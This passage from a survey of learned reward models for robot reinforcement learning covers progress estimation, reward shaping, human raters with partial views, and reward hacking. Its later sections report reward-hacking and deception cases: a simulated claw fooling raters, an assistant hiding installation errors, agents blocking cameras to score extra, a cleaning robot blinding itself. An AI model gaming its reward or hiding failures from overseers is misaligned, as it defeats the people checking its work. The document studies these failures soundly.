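The model receives the instruction and images of four situations: the start, the goal, and the moments before and after the change. Each situation can include views from several cameras. The program averages three estimates of current progress: the sum of small changes, a comparison of the present with the start, and a comparison of the present with the goal. Small changes capture detail, but their errors accumulate, which the two comparisons help to correct. On three real tasks, policies trained with the average succeeded 85.0% of the time, compared with 62.5% to 70.0% for policies trained with only one of the estimates.

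An optional check gives less weight to new estimates when the comparisons with the start and the goal disagree, as they tend to in unfamiliar situations. It would not help when a plug resting on the rim looks seated, because both comparisons would be wrong in the same way.

### Turning progress into a reward

Paying the robot for each change in progress seems natural, but it can discourage the robot from finishing. Suppose the plug is on the rim with a progress of 0.9. A final push seats it with probability p. Otherwise the plug falls to the bench, progress returns to 0, and there is no second try. The push then earns, on average,

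0.1p − 0.9(1 − p) = p − 0.9

Holding still earns 0, so a robot with an 80% chance of success does better by never pushing.

Tan and colleagues use potential-based shaping instead:

r = r_done + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here r_done is 1 when estimated progress reaches 0.95 and 0 otherwise. Over a whole execution, the progress terms cancel except for the first:

Σ γᵗ (γΦ_{t+1} − Φ_t) = −Φ₀

This holds only if the final Φ counts as 0 when the execution ends. The robot can't change Φ₀, so only r_done determines which policy is best. Wrong progress scores don't prevent the cancellation, but they can slow learning. Without this form of shaping, average success on the three tasks fell from 85.0% to 41.3%, because the robots reached nearly finished states and stayed there.

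The guarantee does not cover r_done, which comes from the same progress estimate. If the model estimates progress at 0.96 when the plug is resting on the rim, the robot gets the full reward for leaving it there.

### Predicting time or return

Some models in the temporal-value family predict how many seconds remain. Others predict the return the robot can expect from now on if it keeps following its policy π:

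V^π(h_t) = E[ r_t + γr_{t+1} + γ²r_{t+2} + … | h_t, π ]

where h_t is the history so far. A critic does the same job, but a value model that starts from a VLM can cover many tasks. Its labels come from results. Once someone has recorded how an execution ended, a program can work backward and compute the return that followed each moment.

Liang, Lin and colleagues cite RECAP, the training method behind the robot policy π*₀.₆, as an example. People label the outcomes, and RECAP fits a value model to the recorded returns. It then uses the model to mark which actions turned out better than expected and gives the policy that mark as an extra input.

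The value depends on both the policy and the scene. A plug on the rim has a high value under a policy that is about to push it in and zero value under one that always stops there. A value model trained on one policy's executions therefore goes out of date as the policy changes.

### Several outputs from one model

In *ROBOMETER*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) trained a single VLM to estimate progress and the probability of success at each frame of a video. Given two videos, the model also predicts which one fulfills the instruction better.

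To estimate progress, the network spreads probability q_i over ten values z_i between 0 and 1, and the score is the average Σ z_i q_i. In a successful demonstration of T frames, the training label for frame t is

p_t = t / T

and only the last frame counts as a success. For the comparison, the loss is −log P, where P is the probability the network gives to the video that really is better. The researchers reduce both videos to eight frames so that the network cannot use length as a clue. In reinforcement learning, the robot receives the progress score as a dense reward, and the success output ends the execution.

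*Large Reward Models*, by Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), uses three separately trained versions of one VLM to produce rewards. The first compares two frames and gives a reward of +1 or −1, the second estimates progress in steps of 0.1, and the third gives 1 for a finished task and 0 otherwise. All three improved policies in simulation, and the progress reward improved them the most.

### Elapsed time as a stand-in for progress

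Training a progress model requires a progress label for each frame, such as how far a plug has been inserted. Videos of real robots don't come with these labels, and adding them by hand to a million demonstrations would cost too much. VLAC, Robometer and Large Reward Models therefore assume that a successful demonstration advances steadily, and they use elapsed time as the label.

Suppose a ten-second demonstration of the plug task has four steps. Grasping the plug takes 4 seconds, carrying it over and lining it up takes 5, pushing it in takes 0.9, and the latch closes in the last 0.1. The middle column shows the labels t/T. Tan and colleagues had people mark where each step ends and then divided progress evenly among the steps, which gives roughly the values in the right column.

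| Moment | Label from time | Label from marked steps |
|---|---|---|
| Plug grasped | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Plug resting on the rim | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Plug fully in, latch open | 0.99 | 0.75 |
| Latch closed | 1.00 | 1.00 |

When progress labels are based on elapsed time, a policy that always leaves the plug on the rim gets 90% of the available progress, and a policy that leaves the latch open loses 1%. Labels based on marked steps describe the task much better, though they don't make a hidden latch visible in the video.

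Time labels also rise while a demonstrator pauses, or drops the plug and picks it up. Recordings often continue after the task is finished, so Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues inspected ten executions from each data source to find where the task ended.

Elapsed time is also hard to predict from an image, because some people work faster than others. Wu and colleagues found that their trained progress model chose the exact time label for 13.9% of test frames and was off by 0.30 on average. If the test frames were spread evenly over the eleven possible labels, always answering 0.5 would give a smaller average error, about 0.27. The model's scores did improve policies in simulation, so they must contain information that the average error doesn't reflect. But such a model is far from accurately measuring how much of a task is complete.

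### Making failures out of successes

Successful demonstrations cannot show a model what losing progress looks like. The easiest remedy is to play them backward. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues play part of a successful video forward and then in reverse, with progress labels that fall during the reversed part. This teaches the network that a plug leaving the socket is a loss of progress. But a reversed insertion shows the gripper smoothly drawing the plug out, while a real plug can slip from the fingers, tilt and drop. Liang, Lin and colleagues point out that such events unfold forward in time.

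Researchers can also keep the video and change the instruction. For RoboReward, a VLM described each successful video, and language models proposed other instructions that the robot in the video had carried out only partly or not at all. A check then discarded bad examples. A video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot might count as a partial success at putting the pepper on a shelf and a complete failure at cleaning the pot. The team also cut successful videos short to create unfinished attempts.

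Both kinds of artificial failure made the smaller RoboReward model much more accurate. Its average error was 0.85 grades with all the training data, 1.08 without the shortened videos, and 1.45 without either kind. But these failures teach rather coarse distinctions. Changed instructions train the network to detect a wrong object or goal, and shortened videos train it to detect missing steps. Neither produces a video in which the robot pushes a plug, lets go and moves away even though the plug isn't in.

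Engineers can produce video of failures in a simulator by making the gripper slip or miss. The simulator's state supplies exact labels that decrease when the plug falls. According to the survey, the drawback is that these failures share the simulator's appearance and physics and include only the kinds of mistake that someone thought to program. A model may learn the quirks of the simulated mistakes instead of what makes them failures.

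### The case for real failures

Real failures are plentiful, but it is hard to measure how much progress a robot had made at each moment of a failed attempt. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues therefore use unlabeled failures only in comparisons. The network learns that a successful video is better than a failed video of the same task, so nobody has to score the progress in the failed one.

They measured the effect on 976 new executions from three universities. The first measure in this table is the correlation between the score and the frame number in successful videos. The second, Kendall's τ, is based on pairs of failed, partly successful and successful executions. It is the share of pairs ranked in the right order minus the share ranked in the wrong order.

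| Training | Agreement with time | Ranking of executions |
|---|---|---|
| Progress labels only | 0.93 | 0.31 |
| Plus comparisons, without failed executions | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Plus failed executions | 0.94 | 0.64 |

The second measure doubles, but the first barely changes, so a developer who looked only at successful videos would conclude that failure data made no difference. In a smaller simulation test, adding 1,929 simulated failures raised the ranking score on unseen tasks from 0.74 to 0.92.

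In the 2026 position paper *Good Embodied Reward Models Need Bad Behavior Data*, Tian, Wu and Bajcsy argue that reward models should be trained on data on bad behavior. The main evidence comes from Liang, Lin and colleagues, who report that learned reward models on a real robot gave too much reward to behavior that human evaluators rejected because it was unsafe or only looked like the task. Artificial failures include few such cases. A reversed or shortened video of a careful demonstration still shows a careful robot, so it can't teach a model to penalize a robot that crushes a plug against a socket.

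This gap is more serious for a learning robot, because it spends much of its early training failing in ways that no demonstrator would. VICE collected examples of these failures automatically because it retrained its success classifier on the robot's own images. The general models usually stay fixed while the policy learns, so their training data has to include such failures from the start.

The RoboReward experiments suggest that real failures help most when they come from many robots and tasks. The version trained without artificial failures still had real ones, from human-scored executions on a single type of robot. It graded new executions on that robot as accurately as the full model did, but was much less accurate across the whole benchmark. Collections of real failures from many robots and tasks are still small compared with the number of successful demonstrations.

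### Results on real robots

Four of these models have served as rewards for reinforcement learning on real robots. In each case, the robot started from a policy already trained on demonstrations.

| Source and model | Tasks | Success before | Success after | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhai and colleagues, VLAC | Four, average | about 30% | 88% | No other reward |
| Lee and colleagues, RoboReward 8B | Open a drawer | 10% | 80% | Human reward, 90% |
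| | Move a toy monkey | 5% | 50% | Human reward, 75% |
| Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, Robometer | One stage | 20% | 85% | RoboReward 4B, 55% |
| | Two stages | 20% | 70% | RoboReward 4B, 20% |
| Tan and colleagues, Robo-Dopamine | Eight, average | near zero | 95% | Sparse reward, 68% |

Zhai and colleagues used VLAC's reward to train robots to scoop rice, unfold a mat, move a bowl and sweep a table, with one camera in front of the robot. Success rose from about 30% to about 90% within 200 executions. The final average was 88% without human help, and 93% to 98% when people added demonstrations or chose difficult starting positions. Each rate is based on ten trials per task. The experiment shows that the reward was good enough to learn from, but the team didn't train the same policy with any other reward, so it's unclear how much VLAC's reward contributed.

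The RoboReward experiment is the most informative about the reward, because only the reward changed between runs. The team trained each policy for 6,000 steps and tested it 20 times. On the drawer task, training with the model's grades gave most of the benefit of having a person score every attempt, but it gave less of that benefit on the toy task. When Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a commercial model that Google trained for robotics, provided the reward, the policy succeeded in only 45% of tests on the drawer and 10% on the toy.

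On the one-stage task, the robot succeeded in 17 of 20 trials with Robometer and 11 of 20 with RoboReward, a difference that could be luck. On the two-stage task, it succeeded 14 times with Robometer and 4 with RoboReward. RoboReward often gave its top grade when the robot picked up the wrong object, which ended the execution and reinforced the mistake. The comparison is a little unfair to RoboReward, because its designers meant it to grade finished executions, and here it also had to supply rewards along the way and determine when to stop.

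Robo-Dopamine used the most demanding tasks, including inserting a square part, completing a circuit and putting the cap on a pen. Training took about 150 executions, or roughly an hour, with a person available to intervene. (The paper gives 150 both as the number needed to reach 95% success and as the number needed to get 80% of the way to that rate.) On ten simulated tasks, its reward led to only slightly higher final success than a sparse reward, 81.0% against 79.9%, but reached that level with about 30% fewer executions.

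### Do more cameras solve the problem of hidden objects?

Tan and colleagues also tested how well their model could judge outcomes from one viewpoint and from several. They recorded 180 attempts by a robot to stack blocks, fold a T-shirt or clear a desk. A third succeeded, a third partly succeeded, and a third failed. The model classified 83.9% of the attempts correctly from a single view, the same as GPT-5, and 92.8% from several views, a difference of 16 attempts.

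The team attributes the gain to seeing past occlusions, such as a hand covering a block during stacking. That is plausible, but they do not report which executions had a blocked view, and extra views can also help by showing depth or a sharper image. The model improved on all three tasks, by four executions on folding and by six each on stacking and clearing. For the plug, a second camera might show the gap at the socket, but not a latch that closes inside the housing.

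### What a new task costs

A HIL-SERL success classifier needs about five minutes of data collection per task, plus time to train a small network and correct its mistakes. RoboReward, Robometer and TOPReward need only a written instruction. Robo-Dopamine needs one demonstration and a round of fine-tuning. Without them, average success on three tasks fell from 85.0% to 63.2%, partly because the model sometimes rewarded bad actions and penalized good ones.

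A general model therefore saves only a few minutes of data collection on a single task. The saving matters more with dozens of tasks or when the instructions keep changing. Unlike a yes-or-no classifier, progress scores also guide the robot during the task. However, the models are large. VLAC used a separate GPU to compute rewards during training, and Wu and colleagues query their model only every few steps and reuse the last reward in between.

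Developers only have to train a general model once. Training Robo-Dopamine's took more than 3,400 hours of video, and people marked the steps in it. Users still have to check a general model on their own task by recording and labeling some failures, which is much of the work of making a classifier. None of these teams compared a general model with a single-task classifier on the same robot and task, so their results don't show which gives the better policy for the same effort.

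An engineer can also combine a general reward model with a task-specific check for success. In the Robo-Dopamine formula, r_done could come from a classifier trained on close-up images or from an instrumented practice socket, while the general model supplies only the progress terms. Those terms help the robot find the socket but cancel out over the execution, so the robot would earn nothing for leaving the plug on the rim.

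## Rewards from people who see only part of the scene

People can judge whether a shirt is neatly folded without writing a formula for neatness, and they provide many of the labels used to train success classifiers and reward models. But a person who watches a video of the plug task sees only what the camera recorded. If the gripper hides the socket, the person has to guess whether the robot succeeded, and the reward is based on that guess.

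### Labels, comparisons and corrections

The simplest human judgment is a success label, a yes or no for a whole execution. In a comparison, a person picks the better of two clips, which is useful for a task like a backflip, where success is hard to define. In a correction, a person takes over the controls when the robot goes wrong, as in HIL-SERL, and the learning algorithm treats the person's actions as good examples.

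Comparisons need an extra step to become rewards. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed people pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, from simulated robots and video games. They trained a network r̂ to predict the choices:

P(clip 1 preferred) = exp(Σ r̂₁) / (exp(Σ r̂₁) + exp(Σ r̂₂))

Here Σ r̂₁ is the total predicted reward over clip 1. If the total is 2 for clip 1 and 1 for clip 2, the network predicts that people will choose clip 1 about 73% of the time. Training raises the probability the network assigns to the choices people made, and the policy learns from r̂ as if it were the true reward.

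Raters took three to five seconds per answer. Policies trained on 700 answers per task did nearly as well on eight simulated robotics tasks as policies trained on the true reward. The researchers assumed that raters answer at random 10% of the time. This accounts for lapses of attention, but not for a mistake that every rater makes because the camera is in the wrong place.

### How π∗0.6 learned from success labels

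The robotics company Physical Intelligence has used success labels and corrections on much longer tasks. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2026), in *π∗0.6*, trained two-armed robots to fold laundry, assemble cardboard boxes and make espresso. The policy is a vision-language-action model, a network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs motor commands. The images came from one camera between the arms and one on each wrist.

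People labeled each execution as a success or a failure. To report success rates, the team had annotators check specific qualities, such as how well the robot had folded a shirt, or whether a box was undamaged and whether it was stably stacked, then combined these judgments into a single yes or no. Time limits ranged from 200 seconds for an espresso to 600 seconds for a box.

The training method is RECAP, the value-model approach mentioned earlier. It turns each label into a reward at every step:

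- −1 for each step before the last;
- 0 at the end of a success;
- −C at the end of a failure, where C is a large constant.

The return of a successful execution is therefore minus the number of steps it took, so faster successes have higher returns. The value model learns to predict this return from the current observation and the instruction.

RECAP then estimates the advantage of each action, which is how much better things went than the value model expected. For an estimate that looks N steps ahead,

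A = r_t + … + r_{t+N−1} + V(o_{t+N}) − V(o_t)

Suppose the value model predicts that a robot handling a plug needs 400 more steps, and 50 steps later it predicts 300 more. The advantage is −50 − 300 + 400 = 50, because the robot is 50 steps ahead of the first prediction. If the plug slips instead and the estimate rises to 600 steps, the advantage is −250.

Actions whose advantage is above a task-specific threshold get the text "Advantage: positive" as an extra input to the policy, and the others get "Advantage: negative". The policy trains on both kinds. When the robot is working, this input is always "Advantage: positive", so the policy produces the kind of action that was associated with better results.

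RECAP marks all human corrections as positive, although Amin and colleagues acknowledge that operators do not always act optimally and that taking over can disrupt the task. In the original version of the paper (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025), they add that corrections do little to improve subtler qualities such as overall speed. When the team removed the robot's own attempts from the T-shirt training data and kept the demonstrations and corrections, the policy did worse.

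On espresso and mixed laundry, learning from on-robot data more than doubled successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate, compared with fine-tuning the same model only on demonstrations. Success rates passed 90% on every task except mixed laundry, which the team tested on button-up shirts. One policy made espresso for 13 hours straight. In a stricter test, a T-shirt counted as folded only if its collar was centered and facing up, and the robot started from a position from which the earlier policy often failed. After two rounds of 600 attempts each, with no corrections, the new policy succeeded 97% of the time.

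This took a lot of human work. For the boxes, each of two rounds used 600 autonomous attempts and 360 with corrections, and people also had to reset the scene. People supplied the training labels and judged the successes behind the reported rates, so a defect that nobody could see would be missing from both, which matters much more for a latch than for a collar.

Even with correct labels, the method can favor an action that causes a failure. According to a footnote in the 2025 version, the method treats the observation as if it were the state, a common simplification. Suppose a technician tugs every plug and labels it correctly, and most plugs that look seated are seated. The value model will give a high value to any image of a plug that looks seated. An action that leaves the plug on the rim but looking seated then raises the estimate and can get a positive mark. If the execution continues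 for more than N steps afterward, the penalty for failure falls on later actions, such as moving the arm away.

### A claw between the camera and the object

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), an early work on clip comparisons, describes the best-known case of a robot fooling its raters. A simulated robot was supposed to grasp an object, but it learned to hold its claw between the camera and the object, which looked like a successful grasp on video.

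*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu et al., 2026) retells the story in a collection of 26 anecdotes about unexpected behavior by AI systems. It stresses that people watched from a single viewpoint, from which a claw in front of an object could look like a claw around it. People preferred clips that looked like grasping, the reward network learned to score such clips highly, and reinforcement learning made them more common. This did not require the policy to have any concept of a rater or any intention to deceive.

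OpenAI fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier for raters to judge, without changing the learning algorithm. OpenAI gives no success rates from before or after the change. With a real robot, stripes on the table or a second camera at right angles to the first might also help raters judge depth.

### The rater's belief becomes the reward

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, developed a theory of what happens when raters see only part of the scene. Let s be the full sequence of states in an execution, G(s) its true return, and O(s) what the rater sees. The rater can't observe s, so the rater forms a belief B(s′ | O(s)), the probability of each sequence s′ that might have happened. The rater's estimate of the return is

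G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | O(s)) G(s′)

summed over all s′. The rater tends to prefer the execution with the higher estimate. Standard training assumes that the rater saw everything, so it learns G_obs and treats it as G. With unlimited comparisons, it selects the policy with the highest

J_obs(π) = E[ G_obs(s) ]

when it should select the one with the highest J(π) = E[ G(s) ]. In other words, it selects the policy whose executions look best to the rater.

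As with the belief-based rewards described earlier, the two would be equal if the rater reasoned perfectly and knew exactly which policy was running. Real raters rarely know the policy, which keeps changing during training.

A rater can err in either direction, so Lang and colleagues define an overestimation error and an underestimation error for each execution:

E⁺(s) = max(0, G_obs(s) − G(s))
E⁻(s) = max(0, G(s) − G_obs(s))

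Their averages over a policy's executions are Ē⁺(π) and Ē⁻(π). These give precise meanings to two kinds of bad behavior, each relative to a reference policy:

- **Deceptive inflation**: the policy has a higher Ē⁺ and a higher J_obs than the reference. It looks better partly because the rater overestimates it more.
- **Overjustification**: the policy has a lower Ē⁻ and a lower J than the reference. The rater underestimates it less, but it achieves less.

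The main theorem compares a policy π_true that is best by J but not by J_obs with a policy π_obs that is best by J_obs but not by J. If the state fully determines what the rater sees, then compared with π_true, π_obs must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both.

The reason is short. For every policy,

J_obs(π) − J(π) = Ē⁺(π) − Ē⁻(π)

Since π_obs has a higher J_obs and a lower J than π_true, the left side is larger for π_obs. The right side must be larger too, which requires more overestimation or less underestimation. The theory assumes that the policy sees the full state, which a real robot cannot do, but this argument works for any fixed set of policies.

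### Three ways to insert a plug

Suppose a seated plug is worth 10 points, and a plug that is jammed or resting on the rim is worth 0. The rater can see a jam, but a plug on the rim looks seated. When a plug looks seated, the rater believes with probability q that it is, and so gives it 10q points.

The robot can push firmly, which seats the plug 80% of the time and visibly jams it otherwise. It can leave the plug on the rim every time. Or it can push firmly and then move its arm to give the camera a clear view of the socket, which takes extra time and carries a 2-point penalty.

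| Policy | True average return | Rater's estimate, q = 0.9 | Rater's estimate, q = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push firmly | 8 | 7.2 | 4 |
| Leave the plug on the rim | 0 | 9 | 5 |
| Push firmly, then show the socket | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Pushing firmly is the best policy. With a trusting rater (q = 0.9), training selects leaving the plug on the rim. This is deceptive inflation: the average overestimation error is 9 points, compared with 0 for pushing firmly. (It also meets the formal definition of overjustification, because the rater slightly underestimates the policy that pushes firmly.)

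With a skeptical rater (q = 0.5), training leads the robot to show the socket. This is pure overjustification, because the robot gives up 2 points of true return to avoid having its return underestimated by an average of 4 points.

No level of trust makes pushing firmly look best, because leaving the plug on the rim always earns 10q, while pushing firmly earns 10q only 80% of the time. Telling raters to be more suspicious would replace a useless policy with a slow one, which is better but still not the intended result.

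### Can a model of the rater's view recover the reward?

If the engineers know exactly what the rater saw and believed, they can look for the true returns that would explain the rater's answers, instead of treating the rater's estimates as the truth. Sometimes only one set of returns fits the answers.

Let x be the value of a seated plug and y the value of a plug on the rim, with a visible jam fixed at 0. If the rater has only the blocked view and q is 0.9, comparisons with jammed plugs reveal a single fact:

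0.9x + 0.1y = 9

The intended values, x = 10 and y = 0, fit this equation, but so do x = 0 and y = 90, which would train the robot to leave every plug on the rim. More comparisons from the same view can't show which values are correct.

Now add a second camera angle from which the rater thinks the two outcomes equally likely. Comparisons from this angle reveal that

0.5x + 0.5y = 5

The only solution to both equations is x = 10 and y = 0. The two views together determine the reward because they lead to different beliefs, even though neither view shows whether the plug is seated.

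Lang and colleagues prove the general version. Let Γ be the matrix that converts a reward function into returns, and **B** the matrix that converts returns into the rater's estimates. The set of changes to G that would leave all the rater's answers the same is

ker **B** ∩ im Γ

plus any constant. These are the changes that some reward function could produce (im Γ) and that cancel out in every one of the rater's estimates (ker **B**). In the example with one view, lowering x by 10 and raising y by 90 is such a change. If the set contains only zero, the answers determine the return up to a constant, which has no effect on which policy is best.

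Lang and colleagues also show that small mistakes about the rater's beliefs then cause only small errors in the inferred return. The size of these errors depends on the camera views. If two cameras lead the rater to almost the same belief, their equations are nearly identical, and a slight mistake can change the inferred return a great deal.

Even if a robot knows that a seated plug is worth 10 and a plug on the rim is worth 0, it still has to determine which one it has produced. The reward program needs an input that distinguishes the two, such as the force at the wrist. Lang and colleagues' theory avoids this difficulty by defining rewards on the full state.

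### Tests with simulated raters

Lang and colleagues tested the theory on two small software tasks with simulated raters. In one, an assistant installs a graphics driver and then CUDA, a package that lets programs run on the graphics card. The assistant can hide error messages from the CUDA installation. The return is 11 if both installations succeed, 1 if the assistant stops after the driver, −4 if CUDA visibly fails, and −4 − r if CUDA fails and the assistant hides the error.

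A log that shows only the driver's success could mean that the assistant stopped there or that it hid a failure. If the rater believes with probability p that it hid a failure, the rater's estimate is

(1 − p) × 1 + p(−4 − r) = 1 − p(5 + r)

Hiding an error scores better than the −4 for a visible failure whenever p < 5/(5 + r). With r = 5, this holds unless the rater is at least 50% sure that the assistant hides errors. When the researchers varied p and r, the learned policy switched at the threshold given by the formula.

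In the other task, the assistant could produce a long log to prove that an installation had worked, although the rater did not want to read the log. The results matched the theory in all but four of the settings tested.

The researchers then gave the learning algorithm the rater's exact beliefs. This version chose the best policy in three of four settings where standard training chose the wrong one. They attribute one of these successes to luck, because the theory also allowed other results. The theory explains the other two, which both came from the task with the long log, where the rater's answers fully determined the return. In the fourth setting, the assistant kept hiding errors. These tests support the mathematics, but they involved no robots or real people, and nobody knows a real rater's beliefs exactly.

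*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes a rater's beliefs in terms of features, such as whether the robot has grasped the object, because people don't assign a probability to every possible sequence of states. If a rater thought the claw had grasped the object, a system that models this belief can count the rater's praise in favor of grasping rather than hovering in front of the object.

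Lang and Forré prove that the intended return can be recovered if the rater's beliefs, taken over all observations, span every combination of features that can occur. They also show that the model need not match the rater exactly, as long as it can represent the rater's true features and beliefs. They suggest building such a model from a large pretrained network but have not tested this.

### What better evidence costs

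For now, showing raters what they are missing is more practical than modeling their mistakes. The estimates below assume 600 attempts, the size of one round in the collar test, and use illustrative times per attempt.

An extra camera is often the cheapest improvement. It requires hardware, setup and more of the raters' time. Ten more seconds of viewing per attempt adds 100 minutes over 600 attempts. The camera angle matters more than the number of cameras. *INSPECT* (2026) uses first-person recordings of assembly assistance to train a system that chooses views for a robot. In replayed gearbox assemblies, people rated its views as better for verifying the work. If a reward model later replaces the raters, the cameras should stay where they are. Liang, Lin and colleagues found that models with separate inputs for several cameras could recover information hidden from one view, but their judgments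 changed depending on which camera was the main one.

Inspection after the episode can reveal things that no camera shows. At 30 seconds each, 600 inspections take five hours, and the robot may have to wait. The inspector sees only the final condition, so a plug the robot slammed into the socket may pass. Some faults appear much later, such as a cable that works loose after a week. *RLHS* (2025) similarly argues that feedback on AI assistants should reflect what happens to users after the interaction ends.

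A physical test, such as a standard tug on the cable, needs no rater. At ten seconds each, 600 tugs take 100 minutes of robot time. They also wear out connectors, can pull apart a good connection, and sometimes pass a bad one. If a fixed program runs the test after the policy has finished, the policy doesn't have to give up any return to show that it succeeded, which removes one cause of overjustification.

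Letting raters answer "cannot tell" is easy to set up, but it yields fewer labels. It also works only when raters realize that they can't tell. The claw fooled people even though Christiano and colleagues' raters could already say that they were unable to compare two clips.

How training handles cases that raters can't judge also matters. Christiano and colleagues left them out of the training data. Suppose that in 600 attempts the raters see 240 successes and 60 failures, and the robot's arm hides the other 300, all of which failed. Leaving out the hidden attempts makes the success rate look like 80% when it is 40%, and the robot isn't penalized for blocking the view. Counting every hidden attempt as a failure gives the correct rate here, but it would push a robot that succeeds out of view to waste time making its success visible.

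A better use of "cannot tell" is to decide which attempts to inspect. A technician could check a random fifth of the 300 hidden attempts in 30 minutes and count each result five times. On average this gives the correct success rate, though with more noise than inspecting all 300. The technician has to choose at random, because picking the attempts that look most suspicious would make the robot seem worse than it is.

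## How policies exploit rewards computed from observations

A person rating a video can score a failure as a success when the view is blocked, and a program that computes rewards from sensor readings can make the same error. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) lists this weakness as "partially observed goals" among the causes of reward hacking. Designers of most reinforcement learning systems at the time assumed that the reward was directly observable, even when the rest of the environment was not.

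Their example is an office-cleaning robot. Suppose it loses one point at every step for each mess its cameras show. It could clean up ten messes one by one, or block its cameras and immediately get the maximum reward of zero. Covering the messes with something opaque would also work. A cap on the reward, one of the remedies they consider for other kinds of reward hacking, doesn't help here, because a robot with blocked cameras gets no more reward than a robot in a clean office. Rewarding the robot for each mess it cleans up creates a different problem, since it could make messes to clean up.

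### Exploiting a mistake or changing the camera's view

When a policy leaves the plug on the rim of the socket, the camera is working as intended, and the policy exploits the evaluator's mistake. A policy could also change what the sensor receives by using the gripper to block the camera's view of the gap, as the simulated robot did when it held its claw between the camera and an object.

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) calls this second behavior input tampering. The paper defines it as changing the relationship between the facts that matter for the task and the observation the reward function receives, beyond the range the designers intended. Turning a camera to look around the room is within that range, but taping a picture over the lens is not. A rough test is to imagine moving the plug by hand and ask whether the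 observation would still change as much as it would have before the policy acted.

A small grid illustrates the problem. A robot should push diamonds into a goal area, but it sees only four squares at a time, and its reward is the number of diamonds in its latest view of the goal. Some squares add a fake diamond to the robot's view that stays there as it moves, like a sticker on a camera lens. The robot gets the most reward by filling its view with fake diamonds and then going to the goal area.

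A robot that uses the same camera for its task and its reward has some reason to keep the view clear. If the reward comes from a separate camera, the policy can block that camera without losing the observations it uses to act, so Everitt and colleagues expect a stronger incentive to tamper. Many of the systems described earlier use a separate camera for the reward because it gives a better view. An engineer who does this should mount the camera where the arm can't block it, or at least record how often the arm does.

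### Rewarding beliefs instead of observations

In 2012, Bill Hibbard proposed computing the reward from the agent's belief about the world instead of from its latest observation. A cleaning robot that saw ten messes and then closed its eyes should still believe there are about ten messes, so closing its eyes would not increase its reward.

Everitt and colleagues work out when this would succeed. In their analysis, the agent trains a model to predict future observations, and the model's internal state serves as the belief. In the diamond example, the robot's view starts out accurate, and the robot can later clear it by trying to add a fifth sticker. The model therefore has to keep track of the real diamonds to predict what the robot will see once the stickers are gone.

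The proposal depends on three conditions. First, the history of observations and actions must contain enough information about the task. If no sensor reading ever depends on whether the plug's latch is closed, the belief can't represent the latch's state, and representing it wouldn't improve the sensor predictions the model is trained to make. If the robot can test the latch, the reward function can encourage it to do so by giving a reward only when the belief is nearly certain that the task has succeeded. The robot might then learn to tug the cable to check that the latch is closed.

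The reward function must also decode the belief correctly. Suppose a network represents a 90% chance that the plug is seated as (0.9, 0.1). After retraining, the same belief might appear as (0.1, 0.9), and an unchanged reward function would favor the opposite behavior. Real networks use hundreds or thousands of numbers whose meaning nobody has specified, and a policy could learn to produce internal states that the reward function decodes incorrectly.

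Finally, the agent must have no incentive to alter its own predictive model. Everitt and colleagues show that an agent has no such incentive when it plans as if it will always use its current model. They assume that the reward function is fixed and that the model affects the world only through the agent's actions.

Amodei and colleagues had already warned that a reward based on beliefs is often too complicated to use, because it depends on events far in the past. A simpler option is to reward the robot only while it follows a sequence of actions known to work. In the diamond grid, that sequence is one step up, one step right, and stop. But an engineer who knows the right sequence could just program it. Everitt and colleagues left experiments on these designs to later work.

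### Blocking a camera to score twice

In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) trained agents in another small grid, with two boxes, a hole and a camera. The agent earns 1 point for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 at every step. The researchers want it to push in only one box, so the episode ends when the camera detects a box going in. But if the agent first blocks the camera's view with a box, the episode continues and it can push both boxes into the hole.

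If one box takes n steps and the blocking strategy takes k steps more, the returns are

one box: 1 − 0.01n
both boxes: 2 − 0.01(n + k)

Blocking the camera therefore pays whenever it takes fewer than 100 extra steps.

The camera in this example determines when the episode ends, and the agent blocks it to hide a success. Many of the robot systems described earlier also use a success detector to end the episode. An engineer should therefore ask what a policy could gain by preventing the detector from working, as well as by setting it off.

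The researchers varied the agent's horizon, which is the number of future steps the learning algorithm took into account. Agents with a long horizon learned to block the camera. An agent with a horizon of one step did not, because blocking the camera brings no immediate reward. A one-step agent would normally be useless at a task with several steps, so the MONA method adds an approval reward, in which an overseer scores each action by how useful it seems for the future. With accurate approval, the one-step agent pushed in a single box as intended. With noisy approval, the agent needed a somewhat longer horizon, but at some horizons it still did the task without blocking the camera.

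The approval in this test came from a policy that already did the task properly, which a team training a new robot would not have. MONA also can't prevent a policy from exploiting a mistake when doing so takes only one step. Farquhar and colleagues think the method is probably unnecessary for current systems and recommend closer monitoring first.

### Overconfident and overcautious reward models

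Policies can exploit general reward models too. In *SOLE-R1*, Schroeder, Weng and colleagues (2026) tested how well such models work as the only source of reward. The robots started with random behavior and had no demonstrations, success labels or human corrections. The 40 tasks came from four simulators and a real tabletop, and included opening drawers, pressing buttons and inserting a pipe.

The researchers' own model, SOLE-R1, starts from a vision-language model with 8 billion parameters. At each query, it receives the instruction, the first frame, several recent frames and its previous estimate. It writes a short explanation of what has changed, then gives a progress score from −100 to 100, which is scaled and clipped to produce the reward. The training data includes 1.2 million written explanations for about 41,000 robot videos. To give the model examples of failure, the researchers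 inserted random actions into simulated demonstrations and reversed parts of real videos.

Robots learned 24 of the 40 tasks to a success rate of at least 50% with SOLE-R1, 7 with GPT-5, and 5 with Gemini. Robometer and RoboReward led to almost no success outside one group of simulated tasks. In the real-robot experiments described earlier, these two models had improved policies that already succeeded some of the time, which is a much easier starting point than random motion.

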